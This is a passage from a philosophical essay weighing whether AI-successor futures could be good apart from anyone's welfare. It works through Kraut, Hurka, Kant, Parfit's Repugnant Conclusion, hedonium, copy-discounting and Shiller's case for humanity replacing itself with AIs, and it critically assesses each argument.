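Philippa Foot makes a related point in "Utilitarianism and the Virtues" (1985). Utilitarianism gets much of its appeal from the thought that it can't be right to prefer a worse state of affairs to a better one. Foot replies that it is unclear what "a better state of affairs" means when the phrase isn't used from any particular person's point of view. She thinks it does have a meaning within morality, where it refers to what a benevolent person hopes for, such as that strangers are well and happy. But benevolence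 is only one virtue, and justice sometimes forbids acting on those hopes.

A benevolent person could hope that the AIs of the successor future flourish, so Foot can make sense of calling that future good because they flourish. It is harder for her to make sense of calling it good because of its excellence, since benevolence is concern for someone's good. A defender of impersonal value might say that love of beauty or knowledge is also a virtue, and that someone with this virtue would hope for a future rich in both. Foot's argument doesn't rule this out, but the defender then has to explain why this love is a virtue and not just a refined taste.

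### Kraut's comparison with phlogiston

In *Against Absolute Goodness* (2011), Richard Kraut accepts that "good, period" is meaningful but compares it to "phlogiston", chemists' old name for a substance they thought burning things gave off. The word had a meaning, but the substance didn't exist, and chemistry could explain burning without it. Kraut thinks practical reasoning can likewise get by with the ideas of what is good *for* someone and what is good *of its kind*. He tests this on cases that might seem to need more, which according to his publisher include biodiversity and the extinction of our species.

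In a review of Kraut's book, Arpaly (2013) explains his "problem of double value". Pain is bad for the person who suffers it, and that is already a reason to relieve it. Adding that the pain is also bad, period, seems to count the same thing twice.

Kraut also objects on ethical grounds. He imagines a woman who teaches her talented son mathematics because she thinks mathematical knowledge is good, without asking whether it is good for him or anyone else. Kraut calls her attitude chilly. Arpaly suspects that the example works because parents ought to be devoted to their children. The same woman would not seem chilly if she were alone at her desk, proving theorems because she thinks they are worth proving. In *How to Be a Friend of Absolute Goodness* (2013), Orsi also argues that a motive centred on absolute value need not depersonalise anyone.

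Kraut tries to keep the intuition behind Moore's two worlds. He says that one world can be better than another without having more of a property called goodness, just as one box can be larger than another without there being a property of largeness. Arpaly finds the comparison confusing and suggests he say instead that we have more reason to bring about one world than the other. But if there can be more reason to bring about a world that is better for nobody, Kraut has conceded most of what a believer in impersonal value wants.

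Arpaly also asks in what sense it is good that people flourish, when it hardly matters whether crabgrass does. Things can be good for crabgrass too, so we can't tell from "good for" alone whose flourishing to care about. The same question comes up for the empty future, where regular maintenance may be good for the machines much as water is good for a weed.

### Hurka's defence of "simply good"

Hurka reverses Kraut's complaint and argues that "good for" is the redundant idea. He compares two hedonists who both say that we should promote what is simply good. The first adds that only what is good for individuals is simply good, and that only pleasure is good for individuals. The second just adds that only pleasure is simply good. They give the same advice on the same basis, so Hurka asks what "good for" has added. It may mean that a pleasure has value because of some relation to the person,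 such as fitting her attitudes, but the second hedonist can say that too. Or it may mean that the value itself is of a special, relative kind, but Hurka thinks nobody has explained what that would be.

He also argues that "good for" isn't enough without "simply good". If one act would benefit Ann and another would benefit Bob, we need to know which outcome is better to choose between them, and that isn't a fact about what is better for either of them. Kraut thinks plants can flourish, but that we should still save a human over a plant. If each has developed 80% of its capacities, Kraut seems to need the thought that human capacities are simply better to explain why the human's flourishing is worth more. The W scores depend on a neutral comparison of this kind, since they put what is good for humans and what is good for AIs on a single scale.

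Hurka's argument shows at most that impersonal value is a coherent idea. Someone who thinks an empty future could be good needs a further argument that anything has such value. A neutral "better" might apply only to benefits, so that one outcome is better than another exactly when it contains more of what is good for individuals. Hurka agrees that people who speak of simple goodness can take this view, and he cites Hastings Rashdall, a contemporary of Moore, who wrote that "there is no good that is not the good of some individual".

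He does offer a helpful way to sort goods. Pleasure is fully personal because it makes the world better only by making someone's life better, while equality is fully impersonal because it is a relation between people, not a state of any one of them. Some goods fall in between. Thomas Nagel suggested that it is important for our species to understand things even if few individuals do. On that view, a mathematician who proves a new theorem makes the world better, though not by making her own life or anyone else's better, and it doesn't matter who proves it.

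Much of the successor future's excellence is like the theorem. Individual AIs make the discoveries, but their welfare is counted in W, so the E score covers only the value that remains. Someone can care about that remaining value without being cold. Hurka answers Kraut's example by arguing that the mother can be right to value mathematics but wrong to care more about it than about her son's enjoyment, which is the greater good.

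### Goodness as what there is reason to favour

Another reply to Kraut uses the "buck-passing" account of goodness that Rowland defends. On this account, a thing is good simpliciter, or simply good, if its features give everyone reason to have a favourable attitude to it, such as admiration or desire. The account is called "buck-passing" because it holds that these features, rather than goodness itself, provide the reasons. Rowland extends it to "good for" by saying that something is good for a person if its features give such reasons to anyone who has reason to care about that person for their own sake, and do so *because* they have reason to care.

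Calling the art of the successor future "good, but not good for anyone" means that its features give everyone reason to favour it, and that these reasons don't depend on caring about anybody. This also avoids Kraut's double counting, because the goodness is not a further reason on top of the features.

On Rowland's account, things can be good for paintings and trees, since people can care about a painting for its own sake and hope that nobody defaces it. Many things are then good for the machines of the empty future too. But something can be good for the machines in this sense without their having welfare, so "good for no one" has to mean good for no one who has welfare.

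A follower of Kraut can still deny that beauty gives anyone a reason when nobody benefits. But the dispute is now about what reasons people have, and arguments from grammar or comparisons to phlogiston won't settle it.

### Hume's critics and Kant's demand for agreement

Perhaps calling something "good, but good for no one" makes sense but only tells us about the speaker's taste. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetic Judgment* (2003) notes that philosophers have wondered since antiquity whether judgements of beauty are legitimate. If one person finds a galaxy of thinking machines sublime and another finds it hideous, we may be tempted to say that neither can be wrong.

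David Hume argues in "Of the Standard of Taste" (1757) that taste has a standard, although he thinks beauty depends on feeling. In a story he retells from *Don Quixote*, two of Sancho Panza's kinsmen taste a barrel of wine, and one detects a hint of leather and the other of iron. Everyone laughs at them until they empty the barrel and find an old key on a leather thong at the bottom. Hume thinks good critics also notice what others miss. They have delicate perception, practice, experience of comparing works, freedom from prejudice and good sense, and their joint verdict is the standard of taste. He allows that some disagreements are blameless, as when younger and older readers prefer different poets.

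Hume's standard is hard to apply to whole futures. Nobody has practice at comparing civilisations made by AIs, and we have no independent way to check whose judgement was right. Hume's critics also share a human constitution. If the AIs of the successor future have quite different minds, their best critics might all admire something that the best human critics all find ugly, and Hume doesn't say whose verdict would then count.

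Immanuel Kant's *Critique of the Power of Judgment* (1790) makes a stronger claim. Kant thinks that someone who enjoys a certain wine should be content to say that it is agreeable *to him*, but that it would be ridiculous to call a building or a poem "beautiful for me". A judgement of beauty rests on the speaker's own pleasure, and no rule can prove it, yet the speaker demands that everyone else agree, whether or not they will. If Kant is right, someone who calls the uniform future ugly means more than that she dislikes it, though she could be wrong to think that anything justifies her demand for agreement.

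### Moore on "objective" and "intrinsic"

Moore (1922) argues in *The Conception of Intrinsic Value* that people who insist beauty is "objective" usually want something other than objectivity. On a subjective view, as he defines it, "this is beautiful" means only that some person or group has, or would have in certain circumstances, a certain attitude to the thing. An objective view is any view that denies this.

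But defenders of objective value want more than objectivity. If "better" meant "better fitted to survive", which of two types was better would be a matter of fact, whatever anyone felt about it. Moore says these defenders would dislike that definition as much as a subjective one, because in a different environment the worse type would be the better one. By the same definition, any AIs that outcompeted us would be better than us, whatever they were like.

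Moore thinks these people want goodness and beauty to be *intrinsic*, which means that whether a thing has them, and to what degree, depends only on its own nature. If a landscape is beautiful in this sense, an exact duplicate must be just as beautiful, even in a universe with different laws of nature. No subjective view can guarantee this, because such views make beauty depend on the attitudes of certain people, and the duplicate might exist in a universe without them. Moore admits that he can't fully explain this "must", though he is sure it isn't causal and doubts that it is logical.

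Moore's distinction allows value to be objective without being intrinsic. If the AIs' archive of human music matters partly because of who made the music, its value isn't intrinsic, but that doesn't make it a matter of taste. Hurka also rejects Moore's restriction and allows simple goodness to depend on a thing's relations to other things.

### "That future would be ugly"

Suppose someone says of the uniform future, "That future would be ugly." Philosophers disagree about what the speaker is doing.

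| View | What the speaker is doing | If someone else calls it beautiful |
|---|---|---|
| Realism | Describing the future, which is ugly or not whatever anyone feels | At least one of them is mistaken |
| Subjectivism | Reporting that she, or some group, dislikes it or would dislike it | Both can be right, if each is reporting their own feelings |
| Expressivism | Expressing her distaste, without describing it | Their attitudes clash, though neither has misdescribed anything |

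None of these views implies that unseen beauty is worthless. A subjectivist can prefer, now, that the machines in the empty future be elegant, even though nobody will see them. But subjectivists and most expressivists deny that any further fact could show this preference to be correct.

But the same three readings apply to judgements about welfare. People of all three views can accept the factual claim that the minds in the uniform future are contented. The claim that their contentment makes the future *better* is an evaluation, and someone can ask whether it too only reports or expresses an attitude. Hurka points out in a footnote that anyone who uses "good for" as an evaluative term faces the same questions as someone who speaks of simple goodness. A welfarist can avoid these questions by defining "good for her" as "fulfils one of her desires", but then someone can consistently agree that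 something is good for her and deny that anyone has a reason to provide it.

A critic who says that judgements about beauty are a matter of taste, but judgements about welfare are not, needs to identify a relevant difference between them. One possible difference is that far more people agree that agony is bad than agree about architecture. This may justify more confidence in judgements about agony, but welfarists disagree just as sharply about whether adding happy people improves a world, and they don't usually conclude that the answer is a matter of taste. Another possible difference is that a person in pain has a point of view from which the pain is bad, while an ugly valley has no point of view. This difference is important and may well explain why welfare matters more, but it shows that only welfare matters if we also assume that all value is value for someone, which is the claim in dispute.

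We can also accept that these judgements come from human preferences and still take them seriously. One argument, familiar from online discussions of human values, starts from the doubt that moral preferences are a special kind of preference. People can care about the happiness of a stranger they will never hear of, so their preferences aren't all about their own experiences, and it is hard to see why they couldn't also care about the appearance of a planet nobody will visit. It doesn't matter if people first valued beauty for the pleasure it gave them, because people often come to want for their own sake things they once wanted as a means. People who are indifferent to unseen beauty still have a reason to give it some weight, out of altruism or a willingness to cooperate with those who love it.

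This shows that a preference for unseen beauty can be sincere and coherent, but not that people who lack it are missing anything. The appeal to altruism gives beauty only as much weight as the wishes of those who want it, and would give equal weight to the wishes of people who loved uniformity.

### Is a reason to admire a future a reason to bring it about?

Gorodeisky and Marcus (2018), in *Aesthetic Rationality*, offer a view that fits none of the rows in the table. They agree with expressivists that an aesthetic judgement is a feeling and not a belief, but they think the feeling can reveal something real, because it presents its object as *worth* liking. On their view, judging that Hitchcock's *North by Northwest* is excellent means appreciating it, for reasons such as its acting and direction. A critic's praise is evidence that gives you a reason to believe the film is good, but not a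 reason for appreciating it. If the film would improve your taste, that is a reason to see it, but again not a reason for appreciating it.

Gorodeisky and Marcus use this view to solve a puzzle they find in Kant. If everyone else dislikes a film you love, their disagreement can be a good reason to doubt your judgement. But it can't be enough to make you judge the film bad, whereas an expert's correction might be enough to change your mind about which woodpecker you saw. Relativists, who say that aesthetic judgements are true relative to the speaker's sensibility, can explain why you needn't change your mind about the film. But they struggle to explain why the views of people with a different sensibility should make you doubt your judgement. Gorodeisky and Marcus say that the others may have noticed a real lack of merit, which is a reason for doubt, but that you can't have their feeling second-hand.

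If this is right, nobody has yet made an aesthetic judgement about the successor future. Gorodeisky and Marcus imagine someone who puts a film she hasn't seen on her list of the year's ten best because of its score on a review site. They say that we should throw out her ballot because it doesn't express her aesthetic judgement. A person who calls a future ugly is in the same position. He may appreciate or dislike a description of that future, but he can only have a belief about the future itself. Such beliefs can still guide action, as when people reasonably choose films on a critic's recommendation. If AIs one day told us that their music was magnificent, we might have good reason to believe them even if we couldn't appreciate it.

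Even if we have good grounds to believe that a future would merit admiration, it doesn't follow that anyone should bring it about. Rowland counts both admiring and desiring as favourable attitudes, but there can be reason for one without the other. We can admire the power of a hurricane and have no reason to want another one. Arpaly notes in discussing Kraut that heroism is admirable, and yet it would be perverse to want more wars so that there could be more heroes. Even a reason to desire something is not yet a reason to act. Hurka points out that we need a further principle, that we should take effective means to our ends.

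Kant goes further and separates the pleasure we take in beauty from any interest in whether the beautiful thing exists. He imagines being alone on an island with no hope of meeting another person, where he might say that he wouldn't bother to wish a palace into existence if he already had a comfortable hut. But Kant says this would not answer whether the palace is beautiful.

Artists pose a problem for such a sharp separation. Someone who spends ten years on a novel often does so because the finished book would merit admiration, and this seems a good reason to write it. Perhaps the merit of a possible work gives people some reason to create it, whether or not anyone will read it. That would be Moore's 1903 view, stated in terms of reasons. A more cautious explanation is that the novelist has reason to write because readers will be able to appreciate the book, or at least because she can herself.

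On the cautious explanation, the art of the successor future is worth creating, other things being equal, because conscious AIs will be there to appreciate it. That reason doesn't apply to the empty future, because its only admirers would be the people who imagined it beforehand, and they can admire it without building it.

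## Is a happy future worse if it is uniform or mediocre?

The uniform future has the most welfare of the four, and its minds are conscious and enjoy their lives. Many people still find it bleak, because its minds are all the same or because their lives seem shallow. These are separate complaints, since a billion copies of Mozart's life would be uniform but hardly shallow, and a billion people could each have a different trivial hobby and still live mediocre lives.

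### Hedonium

The most extreme uniform future is a universe full of hedonium. The EA Forum wiki entry *Hedonium* defines hedonium as the arrangement of the universe's resources that best produces pleasurable experience, and traces the term to a 2012 essay by Carl Shulman.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes how an AI whose only final goal was pleasure might produce it. The AI would turn matter into "computronium", the arrangement best suited to computing, and use it to run digital minds in a state of euphoria. To get more pleasure out of the same matter, it would leave out any faculty that pleasure doesn't require, perhaps including memory, perception and language. It might also look up the results of common calculations instead of repeating them, or let many minds share most of their machinery.

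Total hedonists, who judge a future by its total pleasure minus pain, have to rank hedonium first. Suppose that a tonne of matter yields 2 units of pleasure as part of a concert hall, 5 as part of a house full of friends, and 500 as hedonium. Each tonne left in a concert hall then yields 498 fewer units than it would as hedonium. Total hedonists would keep concert halls only if the halls somehow helped to make more hedonium.

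One reason to recoil from this is that it would probably kill us, since running existing human brains is not the most efficient way to produce pleasure. Haggstrom (2014), in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*, quotes Bostrom's suggested compromise of keeping the Milky Way for humans and animals and turning the other hundred billion galaxies into hedonium, which Bostrom says gives up only a tiny fraction of the possible good. Haggstrom shares the preference but doubts that it is consistent with taking morality very seriously. He argues that the choice affects only the Milky Way, where it might mean having 10²⁴ thriving beings instead of 10⁴⁵ even happier ones.

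The compromise also helps to separate the reasons people object to hedonium. Someone who objects only because it would kill us should be content once the Milky Way is safe, so anyone who still thinks it a pity to fill the other galaxies with it is objecting to hedonium itself.

A wiki entry on the discussion site LessWrong notes that some people welcome the prospect of hedonium, while others find it undesirable and take that as evidence that happiness isn't all we value. A hedonist can reply that the critics are picturing how hedonium might look from outside, as a dull grey slab, and forgetting what it is like from inside. But hedonists' imaginations can mislead them too. When they talk about trillions of happy lives, they may picture people with friends, plans and memories, none of which a hedonium mind would have.

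### A mind that never gets bored

Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile* (2009) describes minds that each lack one human value. The first has almost all of our values but lacks boredom, so it replays a single excellent experience forever. Another wants the feelings people enjoy but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything, so it keeps feeling that it has made a great discovery without discovering anything. A third makes real discoveries but isn't conscious. Yudkowsky concludes that there is more than one value whose loss would make the future almost worthless.

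The boredom example combines an evaluation with a prediction that a powerful AI wouldn't seek novelty unless someone had given it that desire. An agent that wants as much as possible of something has reason to explore only while it expects to find a better way of getting it. As improvements become rarer, it will search less and repeat its best method more. Humans are different because evolution made us like novelty for its own sake. Competition might keep AIs learning, since rivals would keep changing the environment, but that reason to explore would disappear if one of them won.

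Yudkowsky judges that endless repetition of the best experience would be nearly worthless. He thinks this standard exists in human brains and would vanish if nothing that shared it survived, and he doesn't claim that it holds from the point of view of the universe. Even by human standards, though, it isn't obvious that losing variety would destroy nearly all the value rather than just some of it. He says the full defence depends on most of his earlier writing. The essay itself relies on the reader finding the example dreadful, and a hedonist who thinks the repeated experience is wonderful every time won't find it so.

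It is also unclear what counts as repetition. People don't mind that their heart keeps beating in the same way, and repainting the walls in a video game doesn't make it a new game. The variety people want seems to be in what they do and learn.

The mind in Yudkowsky's example doesn't *feel* bored. Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* (2024), a book about life after technology has solved every practical problem, distinguishes the feeling of boredom from how interesting a life is. Technology could remove the feeling and make people fascinated by anything. But if how interesting a life is depends on what people do, and not only on how they react to it, this wouldn't make their lives interesting.

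This kind of interestingness may be hard to sustain. A small child who works out that other people have minds has made a discovery that few adults will ever match, and a civilisation can find the basic laws of physics only once. The human future might therefore become less interesting over time even if nobody made it uniform. If people forgot the laws and found them again, their own lives might be more interesting, but the rediscovery would add nothing new to the history of the universe.

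### Parfit on losing the best things in life

Hedonium would at least be blissful, but *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life* (Parfit 1986) discusses a happy world that is merely drab. In Parfit's world A, ten billion people have excellent lives. In world Z there are vastly more people, who never suffer but have only "muzak and potatoes". (Muzak is bland recorded music played in shops and lifts.) If a life in A is worth 100 and a life in Z is worth 1, Z has more total welfare once its population passes a trillion. The Repugnant Conclusion is Parfit's name for the claim that some such Z would be better than A.

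Rejecting total utilitarianism isn't enough to escape it, because we can also get from A to Z in small steps:

1. Start with A and add some people whose lives are worth living, but less good than the others. Their existence harms nobody, so the result doesn't seem worse than A.
2. Make the newcomers better off and the original people worse off, so that everyone is equal and the gains exceed the losses. This seems to be an improvement.
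3. The result is a larger population than A's, all somewhat worse off. Repeat the first two steps until only Muzak and potatoes are left.

Parfit proposed stopping the slide with "perfectionism", the view that the best things in life matter most. This is different from the theory of welfare with the same name. People can become worse off because they have less of what is good or because they lose some of the best things. *Reflections on repugnant conclusion* (2023), a blog post, recounts Parfit's illustration, in which the world loses Mozart's music in the first step, Haydn's in the next, and Venice in the one after that. A perfectionist can say that losing Mozart's music makes the world worse even if total welfare rises.

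Parfit's later paper *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?* (2016) defends a related claim about "lexical superiority". It holds that enough lives of high quality would be better than *any* number of much less good ones, even though each extra life worth living is good and its goodness doesn't diminish as the numbers grow. These claims contradict each other if we represent value by ordinary numbers, because the total for the lesser lives would have to grow without limit and also stay below a fixed figure. Parfit concludes that we shouldn't represent these values by numbers.

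Critics also point out that the lives in A and Z lie on a continuum. It seems absurd that lives just above some point on it could be better than any number of lives just below. Parfit replies that there need not be such a point, because very different goods are only imprecisely comparable. For example, there is no exact answer to whether Einstein or Bach achieved more. Being a doctor might be no worse than being a fairly successful writer, and being a slightly less successful writer might be no worse than being a doctor, but being the less successful writer is still worse than being the more successful one. A series of changes can therefore end in something worse even if no single change is for the worse.

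That explains how Z could be worse than A without a sharp drop anywhere in between, but Parfit still relies on his initial intuition for the claim that Z actually is worse, no matter how large its population.

Perfectionism has clear implications for a future of Muzak and potatoes but not for one of hedonium. Parfit considers a version of Z in which everyone lives for a single happy day or ecstatic hour, and he finds it much less repugnant because some of the best things in life would still exist. The same might be true of hedonium if bliss without memory or perception is one of the best things in life. But Parfit also says we should imagine the inhabitants of the drab Z as psychologically much simpler than us, since people like us could still compose long poems in their heads. Hedonium minds are simple in the same way, though they are ecstatic.

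Perfectionism is not an objection to sameness either. If every mind in a galaxy listened to the same Mozart concerto, the galaxy would still contain one of the best things in life.

Parfit wrote in 1986 that limited resources would prevent anyone from facing a choice between A and Z, though he thought we could still use it to test our principles. The blogger likewise understands how people make babies, but not how anyone would make a drab universe. It is easier to see how if digital minds are possible, because whoever controlled the computers could decide whether to run a few complex minds or a great many simple ones.

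### When Mozart sounds like Muzak

Mozart's music might also lose its value because something better came along. In *Beauty* (2022), a published conversation with Elaine Scarry, the philosopher Michael Hauskeller discusses Bostrom's prediction that enhanced posthumans will enjoy music that is "to Mozart what Mozart is to bad Muzak". He asks why anyone would want something so valuable to us now to lose all its value.

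Hauskeller thinks the prediction treats beauty like size. An elephant is large only in comparison with smaller things, and on this view Mozart's music is beautiful only because we haven't heard anything much better. He argues that beauty doesn't depend on comparison in this way, because someone absorbed in a melody isn't comparing it with other melodies, and the melody seems perfect while it lasts. He concludes that beauty has no degrees.

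Scarry agrees any extremely good future would have to involve beauty, but she doesn't think new beauty would make the old worthless. People didn't stop revering Sappho when Keats wrote his odes, and they would still love the moon if one of Saturn's rings moved into our sky. She also thinks enlarged minds would probably enjoy Mozart more, because listening to him already stretches ours.

Scarry's examples are more persuasive than Hauskeller's argument. A listener absorbed in a melody may be unable to compare it with others at the time, but can still judge afterwards that one piece was finer than another. If beauty had no degrees, it would also be hard to explain why anyone should regret getting a pretty jingle instead of a Mozart opera. But Scarry's examples all come from human history, and a mind that heard every pattern in a symphony at once might well find it dull.

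The AIs of the successor future might have superb music and never play Mozart. Their future could still score higher for excellence than the human one, because the score adds up only what each future contains. People who mind losing Mozart, even in return for something better, want the future to preserve particular things as well as reach a high level of excellence.

### Does an identical copy count as much as the original?

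Suppose a happy life is worth 10 and an AI can run exact copies of it. In one column of the table below, every copy counts fully, and in the other, each further copy adds half as much value as the one before it.

| Number of identical lives | Every copy counts fully | Each further copy adds half as much |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 15 |
| 3 | 30 | 17.5 |
| 10 | 100 | 19.98 |
| 1 billion | 10 billion | just under 20 |

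The totals in the last column always stay below 20. If S is the sum of the endless series 10 + 5 + 2.5 + …, then half of S is 5 + 2.5 + 1.25 + …, which is the same series without its first term. So S − S/2 = 10, and S = 20. With *n* copies, the total is 20 × (1 − 1/2ⁿ), which gets closer to 20 as *n* grows.

Parfit uses a similar series in his 2016 paper to explain views on which extra people add less and less value. Those views discount everyone at the same level of well-being, whereas the table discounts only exact copies. Three *different* lives worth 10 each are still worth 30, more than any number of copies of one such life. Someone who accepts the halving rule therefore has a definite reason to think little of the uniform future, however contented its minds are.

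The halving rule has serious problems, starting with pain. Knutsson's reply to Shulman describes "dolorium", Shulman's counterpart to hedonium, as hardware built to produce as much pain as possible. If the rule applied to dolorium, a billion identical minds in agony would be only about a third worse than two. Parfit thinks it indefensible to say that further suffering matters less and less, and implausible to apply diminishing value only to good lives. If we did so anyway, 20 copies of the happy life would add up to slightly less than 20, and 20 copies of a mildly unhappy life worth −1 would add up to −20. The whole group would be worse than nothing, although a single happy life is ten times as good as a single unhappy one is bad.

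The rule is also easy to exploit. An AI could give each mind a memory of its own ten-digit serial number, so that ten billion copies became ten billion slightly different lives. Their total value would jump from just under 20 units to 100 billion, which is absurd. Discounting lives by how similar they are could prevent this, but there is no agreed measure of how much two lives must differ before the second counts fully.

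It seems odd to discount a life because of what exists elsewhere. If astronomers found an exact duplicate of the Earth in a distant galaxy, your life would be no worse for you. Yet the halving rule implies that you and your duplicate together add less value to the universe than two different people with equally good lives.

Some people may also discount copies because running the same computation twice might produce only one experience. This objection concerns how much welfare exists rather than how much it is worth. If it is right, a universe of identical minds contains far less pleasure than a hedonist supposes. Counting experiences would be harder still if minds shared machinery, as Bostrom suggests they might.

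### How much depends on the answer

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, ask how hard it would be to reach a future nearly as good as the best we could achieve. They call a future with at least 90% of that value a "eutopia" and one with at least 50% "mostly-great". They list ways a free, rich and contented society might miss out on most of the value available. One is getting the trade-off between similarity and diversity wrong, though they don't say which trade-off is right. If diversity matters, a future of identical lives, each designed to be as good as possible, could lose almost all of the achievable value.

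They see the same problem with theories of welfare. At present, hedonists and objective list theorists mostly agree about how to help people, since education and health tend to promote both pleasure and knowledge. A civilisation that could design minds would have to choose which goods to prioritise. An objective list theorist may think a universe of "happiness machines" lacks nearly everything worth having, while a hedonist may think a universe of scholars and friends wastes resources that could have run the machines.

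A single flaw could do so much damage if the value of the future is a product of several factors, such as happiness, freedom and diversity, rather than a sum. Suppose a future scores 0.95 on four factors but 0.01 on the fifth, diversity. Its average score is 0.76, but the product is about 0.008. Moorhouse and MacAskill also consider the case where each factor takes a random value between 0 and 1. With five factors, the expected average is 0.5, but the expected product is (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03.

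This is Yudkowsky's claim about fragility in mathematical form, and it is only as plausible as the assumption that values should be multiplied together. Multiplying makes sense for things that are worthless without each other, like a lock and its key. Happiness and freedom plausibly each lose some value without variety, but it is harder to believe that they lose 99% of it.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also give an argument that doesn't need multiplication. Suppose value is linear, so each large parcel of resources adds to the total independently of the others. Then some arrangement produces the most value per unit of resources, and the best future consists of as many copies of it as possible. They think this arrangement is probably far better than almost any other, so a future that uses its resources differently will lose most of the value it could have had.

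Small disagreements about value can then become enormous. Imagine two people who agree exactly about how good any single life is, and who have enough computing power for a billion lives. The first counts copies fully and the second uses the halving rule. The best life is worth 10. If a billion *different* lives would be worth 6 each on average, their total is 6 billion on either view. The first person would lose 40% of the best possible total by choosing variety, while the second would lose nearly everything by choosing copies, so variety looks like a good compromise. But if the different lives would be worth only 0.1 each on average, the first person would lose 99% by choosing variety, and each person would regard the other's ideal future as almost a complete waste.

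Which of these is more realistic depends on how much better the best lives are than others. Moorhouse and MacAskill cite Bertrand Russell's remark that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love, though they think he was probably exaggerating. They also cite a preliminary survey in which over half the respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. Both are weak evidence about minds that nobody has built.

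The linear argument doesn't have to lead to hedonium. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that the best arrangement might be as small as a sugar cube or as large as a planet with a long history. Someone who loves variety might be happy with the planet, but a linear view would still recommend filling the galaxies with copies of it. They can object to the copying only by denying that each planet's value is independent of what the others are like.

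A future can also lose most of the achievable value without being bleak. Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people at a time live free and wonderfully happy lives among many different cultures. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the paper, they admit that their intuitions strongly favour a guarantee of this future over a gamble with a 10% chance of the best future and a 90% chance of extinction, but they conclude that these intuitions are mistaken. Someone who trusts the intuitions more than the argument will think that the common-sense utopia already has most of the value that matters, and that disputes about copies concern a relatively small remainder.

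### What welfarists can explain

Welfarists can say that variety and depth matter because they make lives better. Even a hedonist can value variety for people who would get bored without it. An objective list theorist can add that a mind replaying one experience forever learns nothing and has no friends, so its life goes badly however pleasant it is. On that theory, hedonium contains little welfare, and the hedonist who ranked it first was wrong to count only pleasure.

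Welfarists can explain Muzak and potatoes in a similar way. Torbjörn Tännsjö's *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion* argues that the conclusion isn't repugnant in itself, and that anyone who sees a fault in particular cases can correct it by adopting a total view other than utilitarianism. For example, a welfarist could hold that Mozart adds so much to a life that the drab lives in Z, however many there are, never contain as much total welfare as the large population of excellent lives in A. The loss of Mozart would then already count as a loss to the people who no longer hear him.

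This reply works only if the supposed flaw makes somebody's life less good. Imagine a billion planets too far apart for any contact. On each, a mathematician spends years proving a beautiful theorem and shares it with delighted friends. In the first version, they all prove the same theorem, and in the second, each proves a different one. The mathematicians work equally hard, understand equally deep results and enjoy them equally in both versions, so their lives are equally good on any of the main theories of welfare. Someone who thinks the second version is better can't explain why by how well anyone's life goes.

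All the mathematicians feel the same kind of pleasure, the delight of proving something new to them, so an impure welfarist can't explain the difference by preferring a world with many kinds of pleasure to a world with few. The universes differ only in how much mathematics they contain.

Suppose a civilisation deletes Mozart's music and replaces it with a new composer's, which is just as good and benefits listeners just as much. If nobody remembers Mozart or would have wanted his music kept, a welfarist has no grounds for regretting the change.

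## Could the achievements of AI successors justify replacing humanity?

A welfarist who doesn't regret losing Mozart, as long as listeners enjoy the new composer just as much, might wonder whether the listeners are replaceable too. Successionists think humanity is replaceable, and that AI may or should take our place or our control of the future. They often give two reasons without separating them. One is that AIs would have more welfare than we do. The other is that AIs' intelligence, complexity or creative reach would be valuable regardless of who benefited.

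These reasons can lead to opposite choices. Someone who cares only about total welfare should want the uniform future, whose minds achieve almost nothing, to replace the human one. If they cared only about excellence, they should instead be willing to let the machines of the empty future replace us, even though those machines feel nothing. The successor future has more welfare and more excellence than the human one, so people who have it in mind may not notice which reason persuades them.

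### The argument from better lives

Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) gives a clear version of the welfare argument. He claims that once we can design artificial creatures that live much better lives than ours and use resources more efficiently, we should engineer our own extinction so that the resources can go to them.

He assumes we will be able to build minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way, so that artificial creatures could fall in love, write novels and appreciate beautiful theorems, though he says he can't properly defend the claim that they could be conscious. He also assumes it will be fairly easy to leave out our worst traits. We age, want things we can't have and are often cruel to each other because evolution favoured whatever helped our ancestors survive, whether or not it made them happy, but a designer needn't copy these traits.

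Shiller's moral premise, the Future Beneficence Principle, is that we ought to make a fairly small sacrifice if it would make the lives of later generations much better, even if this affects who will exist. The last clause is essential because the AIs would be different individuals from the humans who would otherwise have lived.

Shiller supports the principle by comparing it with one most people already accept, that we shouldn't benefit ourselves when doing so harms future generations far more. It would be wrong to go on heating the planet for profit, even if the people who suffered from it would never have existed otherwise. This ban on harming can't be separated from a duty to benefit if our choices determine who will exist, because we then can't lower the well-being of any particular future person. We can only choose between one group at one level of well-being and a different group at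 another. A rule against lowering well-being then has to mean a rule against choosing the lower level, which people also break by declining to choose the higher one. Shiller adds that most policies with large effects on the future do some harm. If reasons to benefit didn't balance reasons not to harm, we might have to reject policies that were good on the whole.

Suppose the same land and energy could support either one human life with 10 units of welfare or two artificial lives with 30 each. People who choose the human life forgo 50 units, and their descendants forgo another 50 in every later generation. Shiller doesn't base his argument on the better-known principle that parents should have the child who can expect the best life, partly because that principle concerns only the next generation.

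Shiller doesn't want anyone to force extinction on people or to commit suicide. Instead, each generation might have fewer human children, and the last humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He leaves open whether refusing would be wrong, and claims only that replacing ourselves is "the good and decent thing for us to do as a species". He finds it about as plausible that we should also replace all other animals, because they suffer so much in the wild.

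Achievement matters in this argument only because it makes lives better. He considers the objection that human imperfections give our lives depth, since we value things that are hard to do. He agrees that overcoming obstacles improves a life, but replies that artificial creatures can be imperfect too. His argument doesn't depend on a novel or a theorem having value apart from the lives of those who write or read it.

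Shiller compares humans as they are with AIs as good as anyone could make them. A society that can build minds that never age might also be able to stop people ageing, and might find ways to make them less cruel. His argument depends on AIs still having much higher welfare than humans after such improvements, and he doesn't show that they would.

Shiller may also underestimate the harm to people now alive. Many want grandchildren, and want humanity to continue. He finds this attachment understandable but doubts that anyone can give a weighty justification for it. On a desire theory of welfare, though, frustrating people's desires makes them worse off whether or not they can justify those desires. He could reply that only a few generations would be harmed, while all the later ones would benefit. Someone with a person-affecting view would reject that calculation, because the creatures who would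 benefit don't exist yet and would have no complaint if they never did.

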